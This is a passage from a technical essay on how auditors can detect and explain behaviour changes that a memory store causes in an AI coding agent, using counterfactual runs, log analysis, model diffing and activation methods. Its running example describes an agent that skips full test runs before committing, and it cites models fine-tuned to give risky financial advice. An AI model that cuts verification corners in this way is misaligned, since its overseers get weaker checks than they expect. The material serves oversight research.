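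The auditor can estimate in advance how many runs are enough. If the agent runs the full suite in a share p₁ of repairs under the old store and p₂ under the new one, a standard approximation for the number of runs per condition is

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in how often an agent shows a habit, from 90% of runs to 70%, takes about 60 runs per condition for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680. A handful of runs is enough to detect that a habit has vanished entirely.

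A second control replaces the memory with irrelevant text, like a placebo in a drug trial. *VibeMemBench* used a passage of everyday sentences that had nothing to do with software. Its success rates were slightly below those of agents with no memory, so extra text did not account for the gains. The number of steps is a different matter:

| Model | Steps without memory | Steps with a useful record | Steps with irrelevant text |
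|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 50.3 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 56.0 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

Irrelevant placebo text produced about 70% of the speedup that glm-5 showed with its memory, and all of the speedup for deepseek-v4-pro. Without the placebo, a researcher might have concluded that glm-5 worked faster because of what it remembered.

The most thorough set of controls comes from robotics. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, studied robots that must return a block to the tray it came from. They paired histories in which the block came from different trays but the present scene was identical, with both trays empty, so only the robot's memory could indicate the right tray. They queried the control program once with each memory, using the same random numbers both times, and checked which tray each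 action favoured.

In all 64 pairs, changing the memory changed the action. The robot chose the right tray 73% of the time, but it chose correctly with both memories and all three sets of random numbers in only 20 pairs. On a second task, changing the memory changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed the choice of tray. A memory can therefore alter the details of what an agent does without changing its decision. For the coding agent, almost any new entry will change the wording of a message or the order of a few commands, so the auditor has to say beforehand which behaviour counts, in this case whether the full suite ran before the commit.

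Replacing a memory might itself cause failures, whatever the new memory contains. To check this, Zhang, Xiang and Chen rebuilt each robot's own memory and put it back in the middle of a task. Two control programs then succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 attempts, so the act of replacement did almost no harm. With a memory of the opposite tray, both failed every attempt, each time going to the tray in the replacement memory.

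In another test, they erased the memory partway through a task and later restored one small component of 4,096 bytes. Restoring it raised success from 6 of 36 attempts to 20, compared with 26 for undisturbed robots. They also gave robots histories that differed only in an irrelevant detour. They required the entire range of plausible effects of the detour to fall within limits set in advance, and it did. A statistically insignificant difference would not have been enough, since a small experiment can miss a real effect.

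These robots store numerical data rather than sentences, so their success rates are weak evidence about coding agents, but the same controls apply. The auditor can reload the old store with the same software that loaded the new one and check that the agent behaves as it did in the first week. Fixing the random numbers may be impossible with a commercial model, which makes repeated runs more important. Repeated runs mattered for the physical robots too, because a new set of random numbers changed the planned movements almost nine times as much as a new memory did.

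The auditor can also keep the memory fixed and vary the task. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, ask how a driving system with memories of American roads would respond if it were in Britain. They look for the answer in the model's internal states, but the same comparison can use behaviour. The auditor could give the agent with the new store a spelling correction, a change to the payment code, and a project whose full test suite takes two minutes. If the agent skips the full suite only when the suite is slow, the new habit is narrower than it first appeared.

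### Reading the record of a finished run

Counterfactual runs require a working copy of the agent, its tasks and its old store, and every repeat costs money. An auditor who has only logs can instead look for evidence that the agent used what it received. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, present a method for this called MemUse. It judges each delivery of an entry in its context, which they write as

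c_d(m) = (q, B_d, ε_d(m), W_d(m), τ)

Here m is the entry, d is the delivery, q is the task and τ is the complete record of the run. The other three parts limit what the entry can take credit for:

- The exposed text, ε_d(m), is the part of the entry that reached the model. If a length limit cut the entry short, only the visible part counts.
- The prior context, B_d, is everything else in the model's input at that step. If the task description already contained the same advice, following the advice is not evidence of memory use.
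- The credit window, W_d(m), is the range of steps whose actions the entry can claim. It opens when the model first receives the entry and closes when a later delivery of the same item takes over, or at the end of the run.

The window limits only the actions, so a test that fails after the window closes can still show that an action inside it did harm. If the software inserts the same text before every step while an earlier copy is still visible, MemUse judges that text only once.

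A language model then acts as judge and gives each entry five ratings, which Xu and colleagues call signals:

| Signal | Possible values | Question for entry C |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | true, false | Does C apply to this repair? |
| Accuracy | corroborated, uncontradicted, contradicted | Does evidence from the session that C describes support it? |
| Novelty | novel, confirming, redundant, undetermined | Did the agent's visible input already contain this information? |
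| Influence | acted on, selected, referenced, none, undetermined | Did C shape an action, such as the choice of tests? |
| Observed effect | improved, no effect, harmed, undetermined | Did that action help or hurt the work? |

"Selected" means the agent used a preview only to open the full entry. The judge rates the observed effect only for entries the agent acted on.

Influence is the hardest to establish. In an example from the judge's instructions, a function needs a delay between retries, according to an entry that the agent receives at step 6. The agent adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the influence is "none". If it had only asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the influence is "undetermined", because the record doesn't show whether the idea came from the agent or the entry. If it had only displayed the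 code at step 4, the influence is "acted on".

Software checks that the judge has read enough to support its ratings. The judge must read every step in the credit window before calling an entry unused, and all the sources in the prior context before saying that the agent acted on it. To rate the effect, it must read from the start of the window to the end of the run. If an answer fails a check, the judge receives a list of the problems and can try again. This happened for 949 of 15,271 judged deliveries, most often because the judge had ruled out that the agent acted on the entry before reading enough. The extra reading rarely changed a rating. The checks show that the judge read the evidence, but not that it understood it, and Xu and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human reviewers.

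### Similar success rates, little use of memory

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 runs, or episodes, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks from Python projects. The episodes covered four configurations drawn from three memory systems, each run through the tasks four times. Memory made no clear difference to the success rate. The four configurations solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of tasks, compared with 73.0% for the agent without memory. The success rate varied more across the agent's four passes without memory, from 71.8% to 75.0%.

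The records suggest why. Between 72% and 99% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system. Of the relevant entries, between 51% and 80% went unused. The judge examined about 172,000 entries and found that the agent had acted on 714:

| Observed effect | Entries |
|---|---|
| Improved | 421 |
| Harmed | 16 |
| No effect | 64 |
| Undetermined | 213 |

An episode's outcome did not reliably show whether memory use had helped or harmed the agent. Of the 383 episodes with beneficial use, 89 still failed, and 5 of the 16 with harmful use succeeded. In one of those five, a stored procedure for a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a program. A few steps later, the agent ruled out the explanation the procedure had suggested, found the right file and completed the repair.

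Whether an entry was harmful also had little to do with whether it was false. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries, and 10 entries that it contradicted still helped, for example because testing a wrong suggestion revealed the real cause. The proportions are uncertain because there were so few harmful entries, but they fit the case of the coding agent, where C may be doing harm even though it is entirely true.

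These verdicts describe what happened in a recorded run, not what would have happened without the entry. In the retry example, the judge credits the entry even though a capable agent might have thought of the delay without it. The 421 beneficial entries therefore can't be counted as 421 improvements caused by memory. About two thirds of the episodes with beneficial use were on tasks that the agent solved in all four passes without memory. In 71 other cases, an agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four passes without memory, but only 6 of these cases contained any beneficial use.

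The judge also saw the reference patch for each task, which is the accepted human solution. An auditor would usually lack this patch, and it could inform the judge's ratings of relevance and accuracy. MemUse can run without reference patches, but this experiment doesn't show how well. Some entries in one memory system came from discussions of the benchmark's own problems, and three of these entries accounted for at least 7 of that system's 84 beneficial uses.

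### Looking for changes nobody has named

The auditor of the coding agent knows which habit to test, but a company that reviews its agent's memory every month may not, so it needs a way to find differences from the outputs alone.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a simple method. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables". They discarded groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

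They then tested each hypothesis h on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided which of two unlabelled answers fitted the description better, or that neither did:

frequency(h) = prompts where h applied / all prompts

accuracy(h) = prompts where h pointed to the right model / prompts where h applied

Accuracy and frequency can differ greatly. For one model, which had learned to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, about 17 of the 500 prompts. A difference that rarely appears may still be the most important one. The method also detected that this model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model. Overall, the method performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and it described differences in more general terms.

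It failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model showed this habit when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues later judged only 57 of them suitable. Even when each model answered those 57 prompts 200 times, the trained model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of its answers, no more often than the original model. Kempf and colleagues also picked the 513 most promising prompts from almost 20,000 and still found no significant difference. The autoencoder method missed the habit too, because it was applied to the same answers.

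*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to memory by comparing a model with the same model plus an instruction that gave it a personality trait. The software proposed differences without information about the trait, then checked them on new prompts with a statistical correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It identified the trait in every run for all 36 traits, so open-ended comparison can detect a change that exists only in the model's input. However, a personality instruction is easy to detect because it is present for every prompt and affects most answers.

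Their results depended just as much on the prompts. One comparison involved a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, the method confirmed no differences from the original model, so a reviewer who used only these prompts would have reported no side effects. But on 50 groups that asked the models to complete passages about people and other subjects, it confirmed an average of ten differences, mostly vaguer or less accurate answers.

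### Test tasks that deliver the changed entries

Memory adds another way for a test to miss a change. A prompt has to give the agent an opportunity to show the new habit, and it also has to trigger retrieval of the entry that causes the habit. If retrieval never selects C during the test, the agent may behave the same with the old and new stores, even though C strongly affects other repairs.

The loss of sensitivity is severe. Suppose the agent normally runs the full suite in 90% of repairs, retrieving C lowers this to 10%, and the agent retrieves C in 5% of the test tasks. The average then falls by only 4 points, to 86%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop takes about 1,000 runs per condition. If the agent received C in every task, a handful of runs would be enough.

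The auditor should therefore begin with the store diff and write or select tasks for each changed entry. Tasks for a new entry should resemble the situations in which the agent would look it up. Tasks for a deleted entry, such as A, should be ones on which the old store would have delivered it. The log of delivered entries will then show whether a null result occurred because the entries were not delivered.

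It is better to measure separately how often C is retrieved during ordinary repairs and how the agent behaves when the test software inserts C in every run of one group and a neutral entry in every run of another. Simply comparing runs that retrieved C with those that didn't could mix the effect of C with that of difficulty, because an agent that chooses when to search its memory may search more often during difficult repairs, and difficulty may also affect how it tests them. ConMem and *VibeMemBench* both insert memories before the model starts work, so their results show the effect of an entry once the model has it, not how often an agent would retrieve it.

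### Both designs applied to the coding agent

The auditor selects 20 past repairs on which the old store delivers A and the new store delivers C or D. The agent performs them in an isolated copy of the project, so that no test commit reaches the real program. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Memory condition | Repairs in which the agent ran the full suite |
|---|---|
| Old store | 19 of 20 |
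| New store | 2 of 20 |
| Old store with three neutral entries added | 19 of 20 |
| Old store written back after the new one | 18 of 20 |
| Empty store | 5 of 20 |

The first two rows show that the change in memory accounts for the new habit on these repairs. The next two rule out extra text and the swap as explanations. The last row is the most useful for choosing a fix. With no memory, the agent rarely runs the full suite, so the loss of A could explain most of the change, and the difference between 5 and 2 could easily be due to chance. The auditor would have to vary the entries separately to learn whether C would also stop the agent from running the suite if A were still present.

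The recorded runs contain different evidence. Suppose the logs show nine repairs in which the agent received C and none in which it received B. In one of the nine, the agent notes that the full suite would take 40 minutes and runs the module tests instead, so MemUse would rate C as acted on. Friday's consolidation process may have read B before deleting A, but the repair logs would not show this.

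MemUse would be less reliable in judging the harm. It follows consequences only to the end of the episode, but a bug that the full suite would have caught may surface days after the commit. The judge's instructions also allow it to count saved effort as a benefit if the agent said it intended to save effort, so the judge might rate C as an improvement. The deletion of A would not show up in the second week's logs, because MemUse judges what the agent received and the agent could no longer receive A. The auditor would need the first week's logs to see whether the agent had been acting on A before A was deleted.

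The logs can still reduce the work of the counterfactual runs, because the nine repairs in which the agent received C are natural test tasks. Tuesday's repair would be a poor test because C came from it. If the agent repeated that repair with C in its store, it would already know that the module tests catch the bug, so its choice of tests would be little evidence of how it handles a new bug.

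## The view that the change should be read inside the model

Suppose the coding agent mentioned the 40 minutes in only one of the nine repairs where it received entry C, and skipped the full suite in the other eight without giving a reason. Counterfactual runs could show that C caused the choice, but not how. The model may have treated C as a fact about one bug, or as a sign that speed matters more than thorough testing. In the second case, C would probably affect other decisions too, such as how carefully the agent reviews its own code.

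Memory text can influence an agent only by changing the numbers that the model computes after reading it, and the activation diff measures that change directly. This could help most when the agent's words reveal little about what influenced it. Biddulph and Carroll's trained models, for example, seldom mentioned the habit they had learned, though this is only indirect evidence about memory because the habit was in their weights. But memory can also go wrong without an obvious sign. In an example from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small model replaced a stored fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The command it gave was valid, so nothing in the output showed that anything was wrong.

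Some memory stores also contain no text. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) builds vectors from contrasting past experiences and adds them to the model's activations to guide an agent through simulated tasks such as online shopping. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) does something similar with a user's remarks, such as a comment about disliking jazz. A diff of the store would be unreadable in both cases, so an auditor could interpret these memories only through their effect on the model.

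### The activation difference lens

The activation difference lens is a simple way to turn a difference in activations into words. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed it for models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, and treated that subject as unknown. The procedure has four steps:

1. The original and the fine-tuned model both process 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the subject.
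2. At the middle layer, the researchers subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They average the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. They translate each average into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts the average into the model while it processes a prompt that simply repeats words, and records which word the model predicts next.
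4. They add a scaled-up copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts. This is called steering, and it exaggerates whatever the average represents.

One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The third step produced words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". In the fourth step, when prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

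To avoid relying on their own interpretation, the researchers gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and 4 or more required specific details. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights:

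| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better when it had the lens and sent no prompts than when it sent 50 prompts without the lens, even though the texts in the first step were unrelated to the fine-tuning.

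The researchers suspect that such clear traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time, even when it reads about something else. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. This made the model's predictions worse on its own training data, but on ordinary text it improved predictions for two of the three models tested, as expected if the constant signal was a harmful side effect.

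Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated example for every ten training examples made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reach an average grade of 2. In some models, the added text also made the intended lesson less effective. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy test cases for model diffing.

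### The same subtraction with and without a memory

The memory version of the lens would start from the activation diff. For a task q with memory text m placed before it, the difference at position j of the task is

Δhⱼ(q, m) = hⱼ(q with m) − hⱼ(q)

An auditor could average this over many tasks and then translate the average into words as the lens does. To control for the effect of extra text, the auditor would subtract a run with a neutral entry m₀ of the same length:

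hⱼ(q with m) − hⱼ(q with m₀)

Researchers have published parts of this calculation, mostly for purposes other than auditing. Mao and colleagues subtract activations without memory from activations with it, but only for about ten features at the last input token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, average the difference an instruction makes so they can later leave the instruction out. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* stores the difference and adds it back in a later conversation when the topic matches. None of the three uses the lens's full procedure to find out how a memory store has changed an agent.

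In the jazz experiment, what the stored difference preserved depended on which text the researchers subtracted, and a naive choice could even reverse what the user had said. The method also worked better for dispositions than for facts. When the researchers tested recall, the models produced loops and garbled text, and they never used the memory as a premise for answering yes/no questions. An activation diff may therefore show, for example, that an entry has made an agent hastier, but miss the fact that the full suite takes 40 minutes.

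It is unclear how much the lens would add when the auditor can read the entry. Entry C mentions tests and minutes, so the average difference might only produce words about testing and time, which the auditor would already know about from reading C. A concept that C does not mention, such as haste, would be more useful, particularly if a neutral entry about testing did not produce it. The auditor could also compare the difference with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with character traits, though the meaning of these directions can change during a conversation.

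The lens reads the first few tokens of a text because narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant trace there. The coding agent chooses its tests much later, so the auditor would want the activations just before the agent issues the command. For a fair comparison, both runs need identical text up to that point except for the memory. The auditor can ensure this by recording one run and giving the model the same recorded steps with and without C. These measurements require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell commercial models rarely provide.

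### Context as an implicit weight update

Memory changes a model's activations and fine-tuning changes its weights, but the two kinds of change are mathematically related. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that changing some of a model's weights can make it produce, without a piece of context, the same output that it originally produced with that context. This change is called the implicit weight update.

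The proof concerns one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each block contains an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer for token x without the memory text. (The letter stands for attention here and has nothing to do with entry A.) With the memory text, the output is A(x) + ΔA. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W:

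without memory: W A(x)

with memory: W (A(x) + ΔA) = W A(x) + W ΔA

The aim is to find a change ΔW that gives the second result from the first input:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W ΔA

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W ΔA

Many matrices satisfy this equation, because it constrains only what ΔW does to vectors along A(x). Any effect on perpendicular vectors makes the matrix larger without helping. The smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, therefore has no such effect:

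ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying this by A(x) gives W ΔA, as required, because A(x)ᵀ A(x) equals ‖A(x)‖². The formula fails only if A(x) is zero.

A small example confirms it. Let

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], A(x) = (1, 0), ΔA = (0, 1)

With memory, the attention output is (1, 1), and W turns this into (2 + 1, 0 + 3) = (3, 3). For the other route, W ΔA = (1, 3) and ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so

ΔW = [[1, 0], [3, 0]] and W + ΔW = [[3, 1], [3, 3]]

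Multiplying the new matrix by the memory-free input (1, 0) also gives (3, 3).

Real transformer blocks pass the attention output through the feedforward network and also add it directly to the block's result, through a skip connection. Without the memory, this direct path lacks ΔA. Dherin and colleagues compensate by adding ΔA to the bias, a constant vector at the end of the block. The context then corresponds to a matrix change, which resembles the edits researchers already use to alter a single fact in a model, and a bias change, which resembles the vectors they use for steering. In a ten-layer transformer trained on small regression problems, the outputs with context and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million.

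The model never computes ΔW, and its weights stay the same while it reads, so the equivalence doesn't mean that the model trains itself. ΔW also gives an auditor no information about the memory beyond what ΔA provides. Calculating ΔW requires running the model with and without the memory to get ΔA, then combining ΔA with quantities that don't depend on the memory.

The paper also shows that adding context one token at a time is equivalent to a series of gradient descent steps, the usual way to train a model. It acknowledges that this alone proves little, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written in that form. The experiments are more informative. A transformer trained on regression problems was given new examples, either as context or as data for fine-tuning. The implicit updates from context and the real updates from fine-tuning reduced its errors at similar rates and pointed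 in similar directions. But regression on a few numbers is far simpler than learning how a company tests its software.

### Modern models need a new update for every token

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) is one of two later papers that bring the theory closer to the models people use. It extends the result from the last token to every position and from the first block to any block, and it accounts for the normalisation steps in real transformers. In this version, each position has its own update.

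Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, cover models such as Gemma and Llama, which lack the bias that absorbed ΔA in the original proof. They put that part of the change elsewhere, for example in a scaling vector or in the last weight matrix of the block. The method also works for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feedforward networks. For a model with many blocks, they calculate the update for the first block, use that block's output to calculate the update for the second, and so on through the last block.

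In a test on Gemma 3, the prompt was for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With updated weights and no prompt, the model produced exactly the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. With the less precise arithmetic common in practice, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable calculation raised this to 100%. Tokens also matched in a test on Falcon, which has a different design.

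The experiment required a new set of weights for every token the model wrote. Each update had to incorporate the prompt and everything the model had written so far. The small example above shows why one update is not enough. Suppose a second query has A(x) = (0, 1) and the memory again adds ΔA = (0, 1). The correct result is W(0, 2) = (2, 6). The matrix calculated for the first query gives (1, 3), which is what the second query would give without memory.

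A different matrix, ΔW = [[1, 1], [3, 3]], works for both queries. But for a third query with A(x) = (1, 1) and the same ΔA, it gives (5, 9) instead of the correct (4, 6), and no single ΔW works for all three. Adding the constant vector (1, 3) to every result would work in this example because ΔA is always the same. In a real transformer, ΔA also depends on the query, so no constant is exactly right.

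Mazzawi and colleagues look for the best compromise. They run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record the attention output aᵢ without it and the difference δᵢ that it makes. The average of the δᵢ becomes a constant vector to add. They then choose the single matrix M that comes closest to the correct update on all n examples:

M = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

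They add both to the model layer by layer and call the result a thought patch. On Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, ten examples were enough to replace an instruction to add or multiply three numbers, with 100% accuracy. When a patch replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely, the share of toxic text fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original model given the instruction.

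Facts were harder to transfer. When asked for capital cities, the model answered 79% of questions correctly with the instruction and 47.6% with the patch. In another test, the prompt contained a list of invented pairs of keys and values, and the model had to give the value for a key:

| Pairs in the list | Prompt, same wording | Patch, same wording | Patch, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
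| 4 | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 91% | 42.7% |

"New wording" means that the test questions used different phrases from those used to calculate the patch. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting and hope to reduce it with better fitting methods. The table gives one reason to doubt that a patch could replace a large memory store, since even 32 short facts were too many for it to hold reliably. The patch seems to work best for an instruction that affects every input in much the same way.

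These results mean that an auditor cannot exactly convert the old and new memory stores into two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) and compare them with the established methods of model diffing. An exact conversion gives a different set of weights for every query and every token position. The weights also depend on what the agent retrieves. If the coding agent receives C during a payment repair but not during a spelling correction, then C corresponds to many different updates in the first task and to none in the second. The auditor could diff approximate checkpoints, but some of the differences would reflect errors in the approximation.

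### Memory makes use of features the model already has

Mao and colleagues examine which parts of a model handle memory. They study four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and divide the use of memory into three operations. In the write operation, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In the manage operation, it compares a new fact with a stored one and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. In the read operation, it answers a question from retrieved memories. Most experiments use prompts based on mem0, a widely used memory system that stores facts as short sentences.

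To find the relevant features, they use transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder imitates a feedforward network but does so through a small number of active features, so researchers can trace how one feature influences another. For each operation, Mao and colleagues traced 200 correct examples and selected the ten features that recurred most often. On examples they had held back, they set these features to zero and measured how far the probability of the model's chosen token changed. They then compared this with the effect of zeroing random features in the same layers. They call the difference the causal gap, on a scale from 0 to 1:

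| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest model of each family, only the manage features had a clear effect. This fits the example of the car and the hiking preference, where a small model could issue a valid update without a reliable grasp of the facts. But the smallest Qwen model answered 34% of the questions correctly, so some part of it must have been extracting and reading facts. The method traces only the feedforward networks and holds attention fixed, so it could have missed that part. The pattern also depends on the memory system. With A-MEM, which stores keywords and tags with each memory, the write features already had an effect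 at 0.6 billion weights.

In models with 4 billion or more weights, the write and read operations relied on a shared group of features in the last few layers, which Mao and colleagues call a hub. In the 8-billion model, the hub consists of about ten features around layer 34 of 36. One of them was also among the top five features for all three A-MEM operations. According to Mao and colleagues, the model already used this hub to base its answers on whatever text it received, and the memory prompts "recruited" it without creating anything new.

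Part of that conclusion follows from the experiment's design. The weights were frozen, and the transcoders had been trained beforehand, so the researchers could not have found a feature that memory had created. The experiment does show that different memory tasks and two different memory systems rely on some of the same features.

In the first of two further tests of what the hub does, the researchers copied its activations from one example into another. In the 8-billion-weight model, this changed the answer in 110 of 200 read examples, while copying other features from the same layers changed none. The new answer was never the one from the example that supplied the activations. The hub therefore seems to carry information about how the model should use its input, but not the remembered fact itself. Copying the hub's activations changed only 10 answers in the 14-billion-weight model and none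 in the 4-billion-weight model.

The second test is close to an activation diff. Mao and colleagues took 200 general knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and gave the model a correct memory, a false memory or no memory. They defined a direction in the hub as

d = ½ (z_correct + z_false) − z_none

where z is the hub's activations at the last token. Averaging the correct and false cases cancels much of what depends on whether the memory is true, and leaves what depends on its presence. They then gave the model false memories and moved its activations along d. In the 14-billion model, moving forwards made the false answer more likely compared with the model's own knowledge, and moving backwards made it less likely. In the 4-billion model, both directions made it less likely.

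They also argue that d is specific to memory, because the same facts without the label "memory" gave a somewhat different direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for directions from two halves of the memory examples. The steering evidence for this claim is less clear. They report that adding d once in the 8-billion-parameter model shifted the balance towards the remembered answer by 0.10 in one experiment and away from it by 2.30 in another.

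### Searching for changed features instead of new ones

Crosscoders are useful mainly for identifying features that only one of two models has. If memory works through features the model already has, an auditor has no reason to look for new ones. This is an inference from the circuit study, which did not test any model diffing method. The inference suggests that an auditor should use an existing dictionary of features to check which ones become stronger or weaker when the agent receives an entry. For the coding agent, the auditor would compare feature strengths just before the agent chooses tests, once with C and once with a neutral entry.

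The hub would be of little use in that comparison, because a feature that helps the model use any text it receives may become active for C, A and the neutral entry. Its activation could show that the agent was relying on its memory, but probably not which entry mattered or how the agent interpreted it. More specific features, such as one for saving time, would have to be found elsewhere in the model.

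Fine-tuning may not be so different in this respect. Earlier research, cited in the paper on the activation difference lens, found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. Fine-tuning could still create a new feature, though, and researchers can look for one with a crosscoder. With frozen weights, memory can only change which features are active, how strongly and in what combination. A combination could be new to the model even if all of its features already existed.

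The circuit study also tested whether internal features could show why an agent with memory had given a wrong answer. The fact might never have entered the store, a later update might have overwritten it, or the model might have ignored it. For each wrong answer, the researchers repeated the read operation three times, each time zeroing 30 features associated with storing, updating or reading. They attributed the failure to the operation whose features changed the answer most when zeroed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this method identified the right cause in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record of each run.

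The gap between the two is six cases, so it could easily be due to chance. The other models were less accurate, at 57.1% with 4 billion weights and 70.4% with 14 billion. The auditor of the coding agent would also face a problem that none of the three causes describes, since the agent stored true facts, read them correctly and still developed a bad habit.

Repairing memory through its features was unreliable. Making the write and read features five times stronger raised the 8-billion-parameter model's recall of facts from 90.0% to 93.2%, but reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's recall from 83.8% to 21.8%.

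### Signs of a memory operation before the agent acts

A model's activations may also show, before any memory text arrives, that it needs its memory. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied 72,912 points just before an agent acted, from 2,521 long runs. A language model marked the points where the agent should have compressed its history and the points where it needed to recall something no longer in its input. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these labels from the model's activations at the last token before the action.

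They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a negative one. Guessing scores 0.5:

| Information used for the prediction | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Average activations over all tokens | 0.712 | 0.696 |

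Input length predicts the need for compression fairly well but provides almost no information about recall. The activations contain information about both. Activations at the last token were more informative than the average over the whole input, which supports comparing activations just before the agent acts. A middle layer predicted recall best, with a score of 0.780, but its advantage over the last layer was smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

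Wang and colleagues describe their claims as "predictive rather than causal". The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the need for memory, such as a difficult stage of the task. The labels also came from a language model, so the probe learned to predict that model's judgement of what the agent needed. To show that the signal causes the agent to search its memory, researchers would have to alter the activations and check whether the agent then searched more or less often.

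A signal of this kind could still help the auditor decide where to look. If a probe suggested that the coding agent needed to recall something before a commit, but the log showed it had received no entry, the auditor could repeat that step with A restored. The agent might have run the full suite if A had been available.

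## Does the stored text show what the agent will do?

Suppose the coding agent's auditor reads the store diff before testing the agent. The diff shows that entry A is gone and entries B, C and D are new, and the auditor has to predict whether the agent will still run the full test suite. People who favour legible memory expect the text to help, because a reader can notice a change in the agent's goals, while those who favour testing doubt that the text is reliable. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement by measuring how well stored text predicts behaviour.

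A store diff can overstate how much the agent's behavior has changed if the agent ignores a new entry, or understate it if an entry that looks harmless alters what the agent does. There is evidence for both errors, and some of it comes from the same memory system.

### Replacing experience with nonsense

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on the content of their memories. They call this dependence faithfulness. An agent uses an experience faithfully if damaging that experience changes the agent's behaviour. They tested 13 models with frozen weights in nine environments, which included factual questions, mathematics, websites and simulated household chores. The memories came from four existing frameworks:

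- ExpeL gathers experience in advance from practice tasks. It gives the agent records of similar successes and a list of lessons.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after each task. It supplies similar past questions with their answers, and a sheet of reusable tips.
- ReasoningBank also learns as it works, but it stores only condensed experience. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice.
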